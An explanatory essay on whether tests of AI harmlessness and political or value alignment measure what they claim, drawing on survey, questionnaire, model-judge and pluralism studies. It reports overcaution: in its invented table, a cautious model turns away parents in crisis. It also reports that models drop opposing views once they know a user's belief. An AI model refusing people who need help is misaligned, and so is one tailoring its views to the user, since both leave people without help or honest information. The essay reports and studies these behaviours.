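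People can't judge a fairness test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures fairness, until they agree what fairness is. Jacobs and Wallach, borrowing Gallie's term, call fairness essentially contested. They argue that many disputes about mathematical definitions of fairness are really disputes about values. They want people to debate those values openly, because debating them in mathematical terms excludes the people a system is most likely to affect. A program could count exactly how often an assistant recommends equal punishments for the parent's two children, but the count wouldn't show whether equal punishments are fair.

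### One concept, two rankings

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels, which they adapt from political science:

1. **The broad concept** includes everything that people mean by a word.
2. **The precise definition** picks one meaning and lists the observable things that count.
3. **The instrument** is whatever does the counting, such as raters with written guidelines.
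4. **The scores** come from applying the instrument to a sample of the model's answers.

To measure text that demeans social groups, a researcher might choose three groups, list patterns such as comparing people to animals or diseases, and add up how often each pattern occurs. She must also decide whether linguists, members of those groups or crowdworkers should do the counting.

Applied to "harmlessness", these steps can rank two models in opposite orders. All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester sends 100 messages about disciplining children to a cautious model and a frank one. Some of the messages come from parents who say that they are close to losing control. Raters sort the replies and agree about every one:

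| What the reply does | Cautious model | Frank model |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggests a light smack** | 1 | 12 |
| **Suggests something that could injure a child** | 1 | 1 |
| **Turns away a parent who is close to losing control** | 14 | 2 |
| **None of these** | 84 | 85 |

A reply could count as harmful if it recommends causing somebody pain. It could also count as harmful if it makes a serious injury more likely, either through what it suggests or by turning away someone who needs help. The two definitions give these results:

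| | Harm means causing pain | Harm means risking serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| **Replies that count as harmful** | Light smacks and dangerous suggestions | Dangerous suggestions and parents turned away |
| **Cautious model's harmless replies** | 98% | 85% |
| **Frank model's harmless replies** | 87% | 97% |

The cautious model scores 11 points higher if harm means pain and 12 points lower if it means a risk of injury. Counting all three kinds of reply would put the models almost level, at 84% and 85%. Both definitions are defensible. Opponents of smacking can object to a test of harmlessness that leaves out a child's pain, and people who work with families in crisis can object to one that leaves out what happens after a refusal.

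More careful raters wouldn't settle this, because the raters already agree. A program that counted every reply containing the word "smack", including those that advise against it, would make a different kind of mistake, which supporters of both definitions would recognise. Wallach and colleagues want to separate arguments about definitions from arguments about instruments, much as Dönmez and Falenska's four-part specification does. Parents and charities could then join the debate about what harm means without having to understand the software.

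The choice of messages also affects the scores. If fewer of them came from parents in crisis, the cautious model would score higher on avoiding injuries, even though its behavior hadn't changed.

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about a test's validity. Some need little more than careful thought, such as whether the test looks reasonable (face validity) and whether it covers all the important parts of the concept (content validity). Others need data, such as whether its scores match those from other tests of the same concept (convergent validity) and predict the outcomes they should (predictive validity). These checks can expose a bad test, but a test of pain and a test of injury might each pass all of them as a measure of its own concept.

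### Questionnaires that force an answer

The Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, has been a popular way to measure models' politics. It contains 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and offers four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place a person on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

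*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that ten of the 12 earlier studies that had used the Political Compass Test on language models forced them to pick an answer. When models were not forced to choose, four of the ten tested never picked an answer, and even the model that picked one most often failed to do so about a quarter of the time. In a sample of the replies that didn't pick an answer, 63% gave arguments for both sides. A developer might want a model to do this, but the test has no way to record it.

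The wording of the question also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when researchers asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". Across ten versions of the question, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and its position on the two scales moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Models also answered differently when they could write freely. However, both models in the wording experiment stayed on the libertarian left, so the questionnaire could support a rough claim about direction but not a ranking of similar models.

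Those models are obsolete, and later research hasn't settled how much the format matters. *GYROval* (2026) describes one study in which answers looked almost random after researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, models' cultural leanings grew stronger when they could answer freely, and a third found models fairly consistent across formats.

Newer models can give different answers to a question even when the wording stays the same. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten commercial models each survey question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time to 77% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so for only 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer about a fifth of the time.

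People's answers also depend on wording, and *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites evidence that models' sensitivity to it resembles human response biases. Testers can reduce the problem by averaging over many wordings, but there are many to choose from. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) has models write an answer, which a program then matches to an option, and counts 144,000 combinations of prompt features in English alone. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that official translations of the Political Compass may not be equivalent, so a difference between a model's results in two languages could come from the model, the translation or both.

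### Matching a survey

A survey gives testers a more concrete target, because they can compare a model's answers with those of actual people. Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey, in which 50,116 people in 30 countries took part in 2023 and 2024. They put 47 of its questions about values and opinions to the ten models in English and kept each model's most common answer. For each person and question, they calculated

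agreement = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of options)

One statement, with five possible responses, is that obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn. If a parent strongly agrees and a model disagrees, they are three steps apart, so their agreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A person's overall agreement with a model is the average over all questions.

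People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs agreed more with the models. Muslims agreed the least of any social group, about 0.05 less than Protestants. The gap between countries was larger, at 0.09 between Sweden (highest) and Bulgaria (lowest), and adjusting for the mix of people in each country hardly changed it. These patterns are consistent, but the differences are modest. On a question with five options, 0.09 is less than half the distance between one option and the next.

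An evaluation can suggest that models neglect certain nations or that they neglect certain classes, depending on which questions count as questions about values. On the full set of questions, a person's country predicted their agreement with a model at least as well as 15 social characteristics combined. When the researchers used only 21 questions about basic personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition or success, country predicted agreement much less well for most models.

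The main analysis also left out eight questions that at least one model had refused every time. Most of these were either controversial or about particular institutions, so the test's coverage was weakest on some of the subjects people disagree about most. Wightman and colleagues also chose not to weight countries by population, so that the largest wouldn't dominate. Germany has about 200 times as many people as Iceland but had fewer than three times as many respondents.

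A model can also get high agreement by never taking a side. Suppose a third of parents strongly agree with the statement about obedience, a third are neutral and a third strongly disagree. A model that picks the middle option averages 0.73, while one that takes either side strongly averages 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall agreement in the study, 0.75. The main text describes it as one of two models that tended to answer near the middle, but the appendix lists Opus 4.6 instead.

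Wightman and colleagues checked what a model that always chose the middle answer would score, and found that a tendency to choose the middle couldn't explain most of the differences between groups. Those differences also stayed stable when they resampled the models' answers, but the overall scores did not. The study is therefore better evidence about which Europeans the models resemble than about which model is best aligned.

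A gap between a model's answers and the survey responses isn't necessarily a fault in the model. The survey asks whether people would be ashamed of a gay relative, and most models either refuse to answer such questions or support equal rights. Calling that misalignment assumes that a model should move closer to the people who would be ashamed.

### When a model is the judge

Free-form answers avoid the forced choice, but someone has to score them, and many researchers use another model for this. These model judges can disagree without making any mistakes. *JudgeProfile* (2026) found that they may agree about a reply's qualities but reach different overall verdicts because they weight those qualities differently.

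Two judges might both give one reply to the parent 9 for warmth and 5 for caution, and another reply 5 for warmth and 9 for caution. A judge that puts 70% of the weight on warmth scores the replies 7.8 and 6.2, while one that puts 70% on caution scores them 6.2 and 7.8. The weights come from how companies trained the judges, so a tester who picks a judge also picks a set of priorities that nobody has written down.

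Judges can also misapply the instructions. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality across languages, three models graded the same 2,419 pairs of answers, and the one from Cohere applied the refusal scale backwards. Researchers who used only that judge might never have noticed the error. The comparison was more reassuring about favouritism, since Google's Gemini rated its own answers as even-handed slightly less often than the other judges did, by 0.45 percentage points.

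Careful checks can make a model much more credible as a judge. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which examines how models treat countries in political conflicts, used Claude Opus 4.5 to score answers from other companies' models. The researchers repeated the scoring with an unrelated judge, hid the countries' names, and had two people assess 50 pairs of answers. The main conclusions held with both judges, and hiding the names changed the scores only slightly.

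Agreement between judges may show only that they share a definition, as with the coders of populist speeches, so it still doesn't prove that their scores are valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies measurement theory to model judges and distinguishes whether a score is stable from whether it captures the right concept. Comparing the judges with raters who hold opposing views would at least show whether the concept is disputed.

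### Starting from what people say

Some newer tests begin with human writing instead of a list of options. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, built PluralEval from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conduct. They split the comments into single opinions and grouped those that made the same point. To test a model, they ask it for, say, ten opinions that people might hold about the situation, and a judge model checks which of the crowd's opinions appear in the answer. As in OvertonBench, coverage is the share of viewpoints that the answer includes.

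Models covered fewer views once they knew what the user believed, mainly because they left out opposing ones. They also became worse at judging popularity. In one check, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two opinions 77% of the time with a neutral prompt, but 71% after learning the user's belief. An ordinary questionnaire would miss this effect because it doesn't include a user who reveals a belief. The effect may matter more than the model's politics for a parent who mentions that she was smacked and turned out fine.

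The judge's scoring is rather generous. Mundada and colleagues compared it with human raters on 100 pairs of opinions, half of which the judge had called matches, and the judge and raters agreed 80% of the time. Most of the errors came from accepting opinions that were related but different. The researchers told reviewers that this leniency affects all models and so doesn't distort comparisons between them, but a model that writes vague opinions would probably gain more from it than one that writes precise ones.

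They also hadn't tested whether people perceive high-scoring answers as more pluralistic, explaining that raters would need to know all the crowd's views. OvertonBench avoids this difficulty by asking people only about their own view. Wu and Bodhwani note that a benchmark can measure coverage only of the viewpoints its collection method captures. Reddit's users, for example, are disproportionately male and don't include young children.

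*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, by Yang, Wenger and So, needs no list of opinions at all. A program turns every text into a point in space, placing texts with similar content close together. The researchers then calculate two fractions:

- **Coverage** is the share of human texts that have at least one model text nearby.
- **The in-boundary rate** is the share of model texts that have at least one human text nearby.

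In their illustration, four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model covers three of the four human answers, because lassoing cattle matches both of the lassoing answers. Two of its three answers match something a person suggested.

No sample covers everything, so the researchers compared each model's texts with an equal number of texts by other people. Five small open models covered an average of 35% of people's uses for a rope and 47% of their short Harry Potter stories, while the other people's texts covered about 89% in both tasks. Yet the models' texts fell within the human range more often than people's own did (94% against 90% for the rope), so a tester who checked only whether each answer was plausible would have missed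 the models' low coverage. The models did worst on unusual answers, and the stories they missed were more likely to use sentence fragments or characters from outside the books.

Yang and colleagues suggest extending the method to written survey answers, where it could show which views on discipline are missing from models' answers. But "nearby" would need careful checking. In an audit by two people and two models, only 52% of the story passages that counted as covered were clearly similar in theme to the matching model text, and 32% were clearly similar in events. Opposite opinions about smacking also use many of the same words, so a model might appear to cover a view it had rejected. The researchers also acknowledge that broader coverage isn't automatically better.

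### Testing what happens after the reply

All these tests examine only the model's output. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposes testing a system at three levels: the model itself, people's use of it, and its effects on society.

Researchers can test the model behind the parent's assistant by reading its replies, and test its use by finding out what parents do next. A reply that lists smacking among several options might lead some parents who hadn't considered it to try it, while a refusal might send them to a worse source. To study the wider effects, researchers could track whether families in a country become more alike in how they discipline children as more of them consult the same few assistants. Results at these levels can conflict, since a reply that seems harmless when researchers read it may still lead a parent to harm a child.

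This proposal comes closest to what most people care about, but it is the hardest to carry out. A trial with parents could take months, and the company might replace the model before it ended. Across a whole society, researchers would struggle to separate the assistant's influence from the effects of changes in law, schooling and fashion. They would still need a standard for judging the results. If parents who used the assistant smacked their children less, opponents of smacking would call that a success, while its defenders might see a company interfering in family life.

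### What is validity worth?

Questionnaires suit developers who release a new model every few months because they are cheap, anyone can repeat them, and they put every model on the same scale. Human studies such as PARETO are slow and expensive. A sensible compromise is to run a human study once and use it to validate a cheaper test. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did this for OvertonBench, and their automated version had a correlation of 0.88 with people's judgements. Such a test still needs periodic human checks, because later models may write in ways the original raters never saw.

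Models may learn the answers if testers repeat exactly the same test. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly because models have probably seen the questions and published results of the more widely used World Values Survey. New questions reduce this risk but make it harder to compare this year's model with last year's. Testers could keep some questions fixed and replace the rest each time.

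Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in ways that resemble how people actually use them, and limiting claims to that use. The claim "this model seldom recommends smacking when British parents ask about discipline" is less impressive than "this model is harmless", but a test can support it. The drawback is that a result about British parents can't be used to rank models in general.

Where people dispute the definition itself, testers can score the same replies under each serious alternative, as with populism. This takes little extra work once raters have sorted the replies. If one model does better under every definition, its lead doesn't depend on which definition of harm is right. If the order changes, as it did for the cautious and frank models, the tester should publish both results. Averaging them to pick a single winner would require deciding how much a child's pain counts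 against the risk of a serious injury.
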